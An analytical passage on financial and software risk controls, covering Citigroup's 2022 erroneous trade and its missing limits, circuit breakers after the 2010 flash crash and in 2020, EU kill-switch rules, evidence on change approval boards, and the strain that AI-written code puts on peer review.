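The FCA described a hard block on the basket's total value as the primary control against this kind of error. Citigroup's Delta One desk in New York had used such a block since May 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The London desk used the same order system but had no such block. The mistaken basket was 111 times the New York limit, so the block would have cancelled the whole order.

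The FCA found that a second existing limit would have stopped every order in the basket if it had applied to them. PTE had a hard block on any order for more than 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume, but only if the order bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. Orders that went through the algorithms had only a soft block, at 30%.

London did have a hard block on the value of the order in each stock, but it was set at $2 billion, about 12,000 times the average order the trader had intended. The average order in the mistaken basket was $1.27 billion, so the block would have stopped nothing if the $444 billion had been spread evenly across the 349 stocks. It stopped some orders because the index gives large companies more weight, which pushed those orders above $2 billion. A separate hard block, at 200 million shares per order, also stopped some.

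Citigroup changed these limits within two weeks of the incident:

| What the limit applied to | On 2 May 2022 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total value of a basket | Soft block at $100 million, no hard block | Hard block at $4 billion |
| Value of each stock in a basket | Soft block at $50 million, hard block at $2 billion | Hard block at $250 million |
| Order as a share of the stock's average daily volume | Soft block at 30%, no hard block for orders using CitiSmart's algorithms | Hard block at 95% |
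| Change in a stock's price after the order arrived | Suspension at 15% | Suspension at 5% |

The lower limit on each stock would not have been enough by itself, because a basket of 349 orders, each just below $250 million, would still be worth about $87 billion. Only an aggregate limit can prevent that, as with the 10,000 small orders described earlier.

The price limit suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup raised it from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic was causing large price swings, and did not review it again until after the incident. On the day, the limit suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The PRA concluded that a 5% limit would have significantly reduced the amount sold.

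The increase may well have been sensible in March 2020, since a 5% limit could have interrupted much normal trading. But a temporary change needs an expiry date, or at least someone responsible for reversing it. In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA found that all ten trading firms it examined had adequate pre-trade controls, but that some had not clearly defined who was responsible for them.

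The point made by Knight's defenders, that a missing limit is easy to identify after an accident, has little force here. Citigroup had used the basket limit in New York for nine years. In August 2020, the PRA had written to firms, including Citigroup, about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. Three months later, Citigroup's internal auditors tested 31 of the Delta One business's controls. They found that 28 were manual and only eight were preventive, and judged 61% of the 31 effective.

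The FCA's fine reflected the length of this gap, because it was based on the revenue that the desks using PTE had earned since May 2013, when New York introduced its basket limit. After reductions, it came to £27.8 million. The PRA fined the firm £33.9 million, bringing the UK total to £61.6 million. Both regulators gave a 30% discount for settling early. In *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024), the German regulator BaFin announced a fine of almost €13 million on a sister company for lacking effective limits, and Banking Dive reported that BaFin linked those failings to the 2022 crash. Nasdaq Helsinki, one of the exchanges affected, fined Citigroup a further €350,000, according to Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*. Citigroup's UK fines alone were larger than its trading loss, whereas Knight's penalty was a small fraction of its loss.

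### Tests that stopped at the edge of each system

Citigroup tested its trading controls within individual systems, but did not follow an order from PTE through CitiSmart to an exchange. For example, the PRA found that testers never examined what the later systems would do if a trader overrode a soft warning by mistake, as one did on 2 May. The FCA found that CitiSmart's algorithm then performed as the firm expected. It divided up a very large order and began to sell it.

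An incident a year earlier had revealed the same weakness. In January 2021, staff asked engineers to turn off some checks in Citigroup's order router because CitiSmart already carried them out. Because of a software bug, this also turned off the router's separate check for duplicate orders and two other checks. Nobody noticed for four months. In May 2021, the router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The exchange spotted the problem first, and by the time staff cancelled the original order, the router had generated more than a million orders.

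Removing duplicate checks is reasonable if they really are duplicates. A test that sent a repeated order through both systems after the change would probably have exposed the mistake. Citigroup's monitoring could not have exposed it, because the missing check also generated the alerts.

### What the trader's approval was worth

The chance that the reviewer would notice an error (*q* in the earlier rule) was low because the trader was reviewing their own mistake. They believed that the basket was worth $58 million and had just seen a figure that seemed to confirm it. Asking them again gave them another chance to notice the error, but no new reason to doubt what they had entered.

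Making every limit a hard block would stop some legitimate orders, because those can also be large. Citigroup's exposure from the client's trade that morning was about $1 billion, and a trader might reasonably have wanted to offset much of it at once. A hard block at $100 million would have prevented that and left the bank exposed while somebody changed the limit. A block at $4 billion would allow such trades, but also a mistaken order 60 times larger than the trader intended. Soft blocks are meant for the range in between, where an order is unusual but may be correct.

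Soft blocks can work better than Citigroup's did. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, strongly recommends them in *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), but advises that traders should have to take an active step to override them, such as re-entering the order's details. Re-entering the details might not have helped on 2 May, because the trader might have typed 58 million into the same wrong field again. It would be safer for the software to ask for the intended value in dollars and compare the answer with the basket's total. ESMA also recommends that repeated soft blocks alert the staff who monitor trading, so that the trader is not the only person who knows about them.

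Another remedy is to require a second person's approval before a trader can override a soft block. Suppose each check costs $100 and each missed error would lose $48 million. If the second person catches four errors in five, the checks save money on average when more than one order in 384,000 is wrong. If the second person catches only one error in 100, they save money when more than one order in 4,800 is wrong.

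The second person would need to start from the client's request or the bank's actual exposure, because a colleague who looked only at the faulty value field would have seen the same reassuring number. The second person would also need to see few enough requests to take each one seriously. A firm could therefore require a second approval only when a basket's total passes a certain value, not for each of several hundred warnings about individual stocks. Adding people still does not guarantee that one of them will respond, as the covering desk's failure to act on 284 alerts shows.

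Software must enforce the rule too. Citigroup already required a committee to approve changes to certain limits in a system that quoted prices to clients. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed one of these limits about 985 times without approval, including 31 increases. The PRA found that the traders did not know they needed approval, and the system did not block the changes.

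## Trading halts and kill switches across whole markets

When a firm's own controls fail, as Knight's and Citigroup's did, thousands of other traders react to its orders, many through software. Exchanges therefore have their own controls, which can pause trading in a single stock or the whole market, whichever firm caused the trouble. US exchanges introduced the first market-wide halts in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 22.6% in a day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and their self-regulator FINRA, traces the rules since then. Many current rules are a response to a much shorter crash in 2010.

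### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices dropped 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, investigated jointly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces a summary of their report.

Prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to offset some of the risk on shares it owned. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The company's algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account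 of price, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

Volume was a bad guide to how much the market could absorb. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose software trades rapidly and rarely holds much for long, and they soon began selling the contracts to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The algorithm responded to the extra volume by selling faster. An algorithm with a 9% target triples its sales when volume triples, even if traders are only passing the same contracts around.

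The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Buy orders waiting in the market dropped to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

The company's algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising rapidly. The recovery therefore came from buyers returning. The regulators credited the pause with giving them time to do so, though we can't rule out from one case that prices would have turned anyway. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee agreed that the pause had worked but warned that five seconds might be too short if important news caused the next fall.

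CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, disputed the focus on one seller, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the algorithm was running. But much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, so net sales by longer-term investors are a better measure. Between 2:32 and 2:45 these came to just over 80,000 contracts, against net purchases of about 50,000. The seller's 35,000 were more than two-fifths of those sales and exceeded the gap between sales and purchases. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, although the official account leaves little doubt that their selling made it faster.

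A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many trading firms had software that paused automatically when prices moved too far, so staff could check for faulty data and decide whether to keep trading. Each pause made sense for the firm, but so many firms withdrew at the same time that some shares had almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges and FINRA cancelled these trades after the market closed.

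The market-wide halt was not triggered because it required a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered it, because the rules did not allow a halt at that level after 2:30 p.m.

### How US markets stop now

| Control | Trigger | Effect | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt, levels 1 and 2 | The S&P 500 is 7% or 13% below the previous close before 3:25 p.m. | All US shares and share options stop for 15 minutes | An auction in each share |
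| Market-wide halt, level 3 | The S&P 500 is 20% below the previous close at any time | Trading stops for the rest of the day | The normal opening on the next trading day |
| Price band | An order would trade too far from a share's recent average price | The trade cannot take place, and the share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of the band | An auction in that share |

People exercise almost all of their authority over these controls in advance. The exchanges propose the thresholds and the SEC approves them. Software then compares the index with the thresholds every second and, if the index reaches one, sends the messages that halt trading without human approval. To restart, an exchange collects buy and sell orders and looks for a single price at which to match them. This requires traders who are willing to buy at some price, but it doesn't require an official to judge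 that the danger has passed.

The thresholds have been hard to get right. The first, set in 1988, were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, then equal to 12% and 19%. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in January 1997, but when the first halt came that October, the 350-point fall was only 4.54%. The Dow dropped another 200 points within 24 minutes of reopening, and the second trigger closed the market for the day.

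SEC staff concluded that the triggers were much too low, because the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945 and there was little sign that buyers had run out. The exchanges moved to 10%, 20% and 30% in 1998, which proved too high to stop trading in the 2010 crash. They adopted the current levels in 2012. A computer now recalculates the market-wide triggers each morning from the previous day's close, but people still choose the percentages.

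For single stocks, the SEC and the exchanges first tried a five-minute pause after any move of 10% within five minutes. This was a detective control because it acted only after some trades had taken place at bad prices. Its replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, is a preventive control that blocks trades outside a moving price band and lets trading continue inside it. When the system began, the bands for shares priced above $3 were generally 5% either side of the recent average price for large companies and 10% for most others. Trading still pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

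### August 2015: stopping was easier than restarting

On 24 August 2015, worries about the Chinese economy sent US shares sharply lower at the opening. The S&P 500 did not fall far enough for a market-wide halt, but the price bands triggered 1,278 halts in individual securities, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Most were in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares or other assets and trade like a share.

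The TRADE attributes all 1,278 halts to 327 exchange-traded products. That is probably wrong, because Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* quotes an estimate that ETFs had more than 1,000 halts, about 85% of the day's total. On either count, the 327 products averaged more than three halts each. After trading resumed, the price would reach the edge of its band again and trigger another five-minute pause.

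One cause was that different parts of the market started trading at different times. Traders normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, nearly half of the securities held by ETFs did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, because of safeguards meant to prevent a disorderly opening. The exchange's staff were opening shares manually while they tried to interpret unpredictable prices. ETFs were already trading, so buyers had to guess what many of them were worth. The delay may have both protected the unopened shares and worsened conditions for the funds that held them.

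Late openings can't explain all of the volatility, since a large fund that tracks Nasdaq-listed companies was also extremely volatile. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, by Gerig and Murphy, attributes the pauses to a surge in trading and to the firms that normally offer to buy and sell withdrawing from the market. Funds whose prices usually moved with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause.

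Some exchanges now extend a reopening auction if it would produce a price outside a set range, so that more orders can arrive. By March 2020, two large exchanges did this for ETFs, but Nasdaq did not. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found that ETFs with the extension were less likely to pause again within 30 minutes of a market-wide halt. The comparison is imperfect because the exchanges list different funds, but Nasdaq has since adopted the same approach.

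### March 2020: four market-wide halts

As the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell far enough to halt the whole US market four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Change at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

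Each halt worked, promptly stopping trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the halt ending. The one important manual step, halting futures at the CME, happened about a minute late. The CME did not receive the automatic messages, so its staff waited for an announcement on a conference call before halting trading by hand. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. The delay did little harm in a market this large, but a one-minute delay in stopping Knight's router would have added about $148 million of unwanted positions.

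The halt on 16 March came one second after the opening, before most S&P 500 shares had completed their opening auctions. There had been almost no regular trading in those shares, so the halt can hardly have interrupted a panic. It may still have been useful, since it gave traders 15 minutes to enter orders after a weekend of bad news. The working group considered preventing halts so soon after the opening but decided against it.

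The group concluded overall that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Quoted share prices changed more from second to second than usual on those mornings, then settled after trading resumed. This is fairly weak evidence, because prices are often volatile at the opening and might have settled without a halt. Most of the group's members also represented the exchanges that ran the system, and their advisers came from large trading and investment firms.

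*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tried to isolate the effect of trading halts with a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group. Immediately after reopening, prices became more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most, and the study concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market. These findings are compatible if a halt makes trading more volatile for a few minutes but also brings buyers back.

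### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

The prospect of a trading halt could cause the panic that the halt is meant to prevent. Someone who fears being unable to sell for the rest of the day has a reason to sell now, which pushes the price closer to the level that triggers the halt and gives the next person the same reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China introduced a 5% trigger that paused trading and a 7% trigger that closed the market for the day, then abandoned both within a week. In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC cited evidence that selling there had intensified as prices approached the 7% limit, and recommended raising the first US trigger from 7% to 10%. The working group later rejected the recommendation. It noted that the S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. The one person on both bodies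 changed their mind after seeing the 2020 data.

Two near misses are limited evidence. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, provided more direct evidence by studying individual trades and quotes from March 2020. It found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts rather than rush to trade, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The federation's members run circuit breakers, so it is not neutral, but its method was better suited to the question.

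The theoretical case against halts is stronger than the evidence from 2020. MIT Sloan describes a model by the finance researcher Hui Chen and his co-authors that compares a market with and without a circuit breaker. The circuit breaker generally lowered prices, probably because a share is worth less to someone who may be unable to sell it when they most want to. Chen also asked whether it was necessary to stop the market so often in March 2020, when the pandemic had changed what companies were worth.

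The design of the halt may explain much of the disagreement. In China, two percentage points separated a short pause from closure for the day. The US triggers of October 1997 were also close together, and the second also closed the market. The consensus afterwards was that this might have added to the selling. In March 2020, after a 15-minute halt, the market had to fall another six percentage points to trigger the next one, so traders had less to gain from rushing to sell. By that reasoning, a rush is most likely just before the 20% trigger, which has never operated.

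South Korea has used its controls far more often. Its "sidecar" suspends program trading, in which computers trade many shares together, for five minutes when a 5% rise or fall in futures on the main KOSPI index lasts for a minute. It stops only program orders in the direction of the move, so individual investors can continue trading. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, counted 72 activations across the country's two main markets by 30 July 2026. The KOSPI had 43 of these, compared with 26 in the 2008 financial crisis.

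The KOSPI also has a circuit breaker that stops all trading for 20 minutes after a fall of 8%, followed by a 10-minute auction, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). On 28 and 29 July the sidecar was triggered first but did not prevent the larger halt. By 6 November the exchange had used circuit breakers ten times that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported that the sidecar was triggered for the second session running on 23 November, with the KOSPI at 4,211. The index had fallen by roughly another third since the sell-off of 28 July, when it was about 6,212.

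Critics quoted by Lee argue that investors rush to trade before a suspension and that orders pile up during it. Others reply that the market had become overheated and was bound to fall. The fall is not evidence against halts, because five minutes without program trading can't make companies more valuable. The frequency of the halts is a better reason for concern, since traders learn to plan around a halt that happens every few days. The United States abandoned its sidecar in 1999, after the SEC found that trading halts could interfere with how prices are set. Its remaining market-wide halt is designed to be rare. When the S&P 500 fell 3.7% in a day in November 2026, it was only about halfway to the first trigger (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*).

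### Kill switches and overrides in EU law

A market-wide halt stops every firm to contain a problem that one firm may have caused. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017) also requires each firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of its own unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue it uses. Its article *Kill functionality* also requires the firm to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. Knight's staff had to search eight sets of software to find what was responsible for its orders. The UK kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU.

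A parallel EU rule, reproduced by Better Regulation, requires trading venues to have a kill switch too. They must be able to suspend a member's access and, in some circumstances, cancel its orders, including at the member's own request.

Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. If Knight had pressed such a switch after ten minutes, it would still have held about $1.5 billion of unwanted positions. The regulation's chapter on the *Resilience of trading systems* therefore requires plans for managing outstanding orders and positions. Firms must also be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and must test these arrangements every year. These duties can conflict, as they did in 2010, when many firms protected themselves by withdrawing and left the market without buyers. An automatic shutdown in a chemical plant is simpler in this respect, because engineers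 can design a safe state for the process in advance.

The regulation also covers orders that a firm's own controls have stopped. Its article on *Pre-trade controls on order entry* requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders. A blocked order may still be legitimate, so Article 15(6) lets a firm send it, but only under these conditions:

- The exception must apply to a specific trade, on a temporary basis and in exceptional circumstances.
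- The firm's risk management function must verify it.
- A designated individual at the firm must authorise it.

The trader who wants the order therefore can't release it alone. Limiting the exception to one trade also avoids what happened at Citigroup, where staff loosened a limit for an emergency and left it loose for more than two years. But the procedure matters only if a control blocks the order, and Citigroup's trader could dismiss the soft warnings without anyone else's approval.

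The duties are better documented than firms' compliance with them. In 2025 the FCA found that responsibility for controls was unclear at some firms, which is a serious gap because the law relies on a designated person to authorise exceptions. ESMA's 2026 briefing mainly sets out what supervisors should expect, so it can't establish how many firms comply. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) had already described an effective kill switch as essential. In 2022, more than four years after the duty took effect, Citigroup's trader still needed several attempts to cancel the mistaken basket. That was an ordinary cancellation and may not have used the firm's emergency switch, but nobody else at the firm stopped the orders either.

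## Change approval boards: does outside approval make software safer?

Knight Capital's failure began with a routine software update that no second person checked. Many companies try to prevent such mistakes with a change approval board, a group from outside the team that must approve a software change before it goes live. Most firms call it a change advisory board (CAB), though it can often refuse changes as well as advise on them. The best-known research on these boards found that they slow software teams down without making changes less likely to fail, though the evidence about failures is much weaker than the evidence for the delay.

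### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Conventional IT management sorts changes into stakes tiers. The Garnet Wiki's *Enterprise change management* gives a typical version:

| Type of change | Example | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Installing tested code through an automated system | Nobody at the time, because the firm has approved this kind of change in advance |
| Normal | Changing the structure of a database | A team leader or the board |
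| Major | Moving to new infrastructure | The board |
| Emergency | Fixing a fault during an outage | Nobody beforehand, but reviewers examine it afterwards |

The emergency tier replaces the check before a change with a check afterward, because a system that is already down can't wait for a meeting. Companies also add their own rules. GitLab's *Change Management*, the internal handbook of a company that sells software development tools, requires at least two weeks' notice for planned changes in the most critical class, so that the people affected hear about them in time.

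In *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, Yates describes why firms set up these boards. Some want to comply with laws such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed in 2002 after accounting scandals. Auditors often look for separation of duties, meaning that nobody can both make and approve a change. Otherwise a programmer could alter a payment system to send money to their own account. Other firms create a board after several updates have gone wrong. Yates cites estimates that about 80% of outages result from someone making a change, so it is natural to want more people to review each change.

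### The DORA surveys

*Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) tested whether outside approval works, using more than 23,000 survey responses collected from 2014 to 2017. The responses came from over 2,000 organisations, ranging from start-ups with fewer than five employees to companies with more than 10,000. The research programme behind the book, DORA, now belongs to Google.

The surveys measured how well a team delivers software in four ways: how long finished code takes to reach users, how often the team releases it, how quickly the team restores service after a failure, and what share of changes fail. The researchers then compared four approaches to approval. *Chapter 7*, a reader's notes on the book, lists the results:

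| Approach | Link with performance |
|---|---|
| An outside manager or board approves every change | Lower performance |
| Only high-risk changes need approval | No significant link |
| Colleagues review one another's changes | Higher performance |
| No approval process | Higher performance |

Outside approval of every change was correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed. Yates quotes the book as calling such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all".

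DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* also examined formal processes in which a board or senior manager must approve significant changes. Respondents whose organisations had such a process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group, and the survey again found no evidence that fewer of their changes failed. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the highest-performing group, so confusion about the rules may also do harm.

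The 2019 report probably contains a slip where it describes earlier research as finding that heavy approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates". Taken literally, this means that boards went with fewer failures, but the report goes on to cite the same research as evidence that there was no such benefit, and the book found no correlation.

DORA's explanation is that delay makes releases larger. Yates points out that if a board meets once a week, a change that took an hour to write may wait up to 168 hours. Other changes pile up, and the team releases them together. A large release has more ways to fail, and when it fails, engineers have more changes to search for the cause. DORA reported that its 2019 data supported this account. If so, it is slightly surprising that boards had no overall link with the failure rate. Boards may prevent some failures while their delays cause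 others, and the two effects may roughly cancel out.

### What the surveys can't establish

The finding that boards slow teams down is easy to believe, because a team that waits for a weekly meeting can't release software several times a day. The figure of 2.6 partly reflects this delay, since DORA's performance groups depend on speed as well as reliability.

The finding about failures is weaker, because firms with fragile systems may be more likely to set up boards. Suppose that 10% of changes would fail at firms with old, fragile systems and 5% at firms with modern ones. If only the fragile firms have boards, and the boards stop half of the bad changes, about 5% of changes will fail in both groups. A survey would find no correlation between boards and failures, even though the boards had halved the failure rate at the firms that had them. Yates's remark that firms often create boards after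 failed updates suggests that this kind of bias occurs in practice. Surveys that compare organisations at one point in time can't rule it out.

The sample may also have over-represented critics of boards. The researchers recruited through their own mailing lists and social media, mainly to reach people familiar with DevOps, a movement that combines software development and operations and favours frequent releases. They then asked those people to invite others. Martin Fowler, a software engineer who wrote a foreword to the book, admired the analysis but noted that the surveys recorded people's perceptions. He wanted other teams to confirm the results using different methods, and acknowledged that he already advocated much of what the book concluded.

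A failure rate also counts every failure equally. If a team makes 1,000 changes a year and a board prevents one that would have shut down a bank, the failure rate falls by only a tenth of a percentage point. No survey of this kind would detect so small a drop, but preventing the shutdown could easily be worth the cost of the board.

This matters most for the policy of approving only high-risk changes, which is the closest of the four to a system of stakes tiers. The lack of a significant link suggests that this policy did not slow teams nearly as much as requiring approval for every change. But the result is not good evidence that approving high-risk changes is useless, since the main purpose of such approval is to prevent rare, severe failures.

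### A million changes at financial firms

The FCA's 2021 study of technology changes at UK financial firms relied less on opinion. It analysed more than a million changes that a sample of firms made in 2019, and about 20,000 incidents that resulted from changes, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021). King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents* reported that the firms made an average of 35,000 changes each.

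Only 1.6% of the changes caused an incident. The rate was 3.8% for major changes and 1.5% for emergency ones, according to Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*. The low emergency rate is a problem for the case for prior approval, because staff often make these changes without the usual checks. The FCA suggested that people may be more alert to risk in an emergency, or that the rate may be low because an incident is already open when they make the change. In the second case, a failed repair might be counted as part of the existing incident.

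Change approval boards (CABs) approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected no changes all year. The FCA wrote that this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism" (quoted in Johnston, 2021, *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*). Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) describes the pattern as rubber-stamping. It adds that most firms were confident they could assess major changes, but that the FCA's wider findings did not support this confidence.

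A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that a board is ineffective. If only one major change in 20 is faulty, a perfect board would approve 95% of them. To judge a board's decisions, we would need to know whether the changes it rejected were the faulty ones, and the published summaries don't report that. Boards that rejected nothing are harder to defend, although teams may prepare more carefully knowing a board will question them, or withdraw a weak proposal before the meeting.

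The number of changes helps explain why boards might reject so few. The FCA attributed about 2,600 incidents to major changes, which at an incident rate of 3.8% implies about 68,000 major changes in the sample, or roughly 50 a week for the average firm. A board that considered all of them in a weekly two-hour meeting would have less than two and a half minutes for each. It could check whether two teams planned to change the same system on the same night, but it could hardly examine the code. The FCA suggested that boards act more like flight control than a check on quality.

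The study also found some evidence in favour of formal oversight. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents. So did firms that released smaller changes more often, which agrees with DORA's argument, but splitting up releases can lower the failure rate without preventing any faults. If a firm splits one faulty release into ten changes and only one contains the fault, its failure rate drops from 100% to 10%, although customers suffer the same fault. DORA's failure rate has the same problem. Smaller changes make it easier for engineers to find and reverse the faulty one, but the rate exaggerates this advantage.

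### Swedbank: a board that nobody asked

An outage at Swedbank, Sweden's largest banking group by number of customers, followed a change that its change approval board never saw. On 28 April 2022, staff changed one of the bank's most critical systems to handle new EU sanctions, and someone set its parameters incorrectly. *Remark and administrative fine* (2023), the decision on the case by the Swedish financial regulator Finansinspektionen, reports that the error stopped about 1.7 million deposits. Almost 960,000 customers saw incorrect balances, and about 160,000 of them could not make payments. While the bank was correcting the problem, 2.1 million other payments were late and some cash deposits appeared twice. The bank did not resolve all the technical errors until 4 May.

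Swedbank's rules required the board to assess the change because staff were making it outside the normal maintenance window. Nobody consulted the board, assessed the risks or prepared a recovery plan. Staff also did not tell the supplier that had developed the system, although it had earlier expressed uncertainty about the change. No emergency justified skipping these steps, since the bank had until 27 May to report the information that the sanctions required.

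The regulator, Finansinspektionen, fined Swedbank 850 million kronor, or $81.5 million (Reuters, *Swedbank receives $82 mln administrative fine over lack of IT control*, 2023). The bank argued that it had adequate rules and that its controls normally worked well. Finansinspektionen answered that good procedures are not enough if a bank cannot ensure that its staff follow them. It treated the violation as a single event and set the fine at about 12% of the maximum.

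The board might not have prevented the error, because a committee is unlikely to check individual parameters. But it was supposed to ask whether the timing was suitable, partly with salary payments in mind, and what would happen if the change failed. Staff made the change at the time of the month when most people in Sweden receive their salaries and pay many of their bills. Swedbank accepted that ignoring the process had probably slowed its analysis of the incident and increased the harm. In terms of the earlier rule for when review is worthwhile, a board can reduce *L*, the loss from an error, even when *q*, its chance of noticing the error, is low.

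A failure rate doesn't measure this benefit, because it counts a failure on payday the same as one on a quiet night. DORA's measure of recovery time should reflect part of it, but teams that needed outside approval recovered more slowly, possibly because their repairs also had to wait for approval.

The Swedbank outage is poor evidence about whether a board's review works, because there was no review. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* draws a more sweeping lesson in its title, but the outage is better evidence against relying on staff to submit their changes voluntarily. Citigroup had the same weakness when its traders repeatedly changed a limit without the required approval. After the outage, Swedbank began building a function into the system to ensure that staff followed the process, which would bring the written rule closer to a hard block.

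### Moving approval closer to the work

DORA now advises teams to satisfy separation of duties through peer review. A colleague, who may be on the same team, checks each change before it enters the main version of the code. The development platform records the approval. Automated tests then check for faults, and monitoring detects problems that appear after release.

Forsgren and colleagues add that changes should reach the live system only through this automated route. This part of their advice is the most relevant to Swedbank, because software would refuse a change without a recorded approval. Automatic limits can also constrain changes that a colleague has approved. *State of DevOps 2019* gives the example of blocking any change that would raise computing or storage costs above a set threshold.

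DORA considers it a mistake to treat all changes equally, and recommends using software to identify high-risk ones early so that people can examine them more closely. It would keep approval boards, but have them coordinate teams, improve the process and decide important trade-offs, such as whether to release a product sooner at greater risk. It also wants the normal process to be fast enough for emergencies, which would give staff less reason to bypass it.

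Yates suggests getting there gradually. A team could skip the board if colleagues had reviewed its changes, the changes had passed automated tests, and the team had stayed within its error budget, an agreed allowance for failures. The board could then spend its time on the riskiest changes.

The advice is sensible, but the surveys provide little evidence for peer review itself, because teams with no approval process also performed well. Peer reviewers usually understand the code better than boards do, but they may share the author's assumptions and deadlines. For a change that could stop a bank's payments, it seems reasonable to have both a colleague who knows the system and someone outside the team review it, with the outsider questioning the timing and the recovery plan.

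### When AI writes most of the code

Peer review works only if colleagues have time for it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests and the AI use of 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they join the main code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within a year, measured by the number of completed pull requests.

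By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The average developer produced 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The company's total had grown by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
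| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages don't show that reviewers' work increased. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 by April 2026. The number with a written human comment therefore rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but this is the pattern one would expect from approval fatigue.

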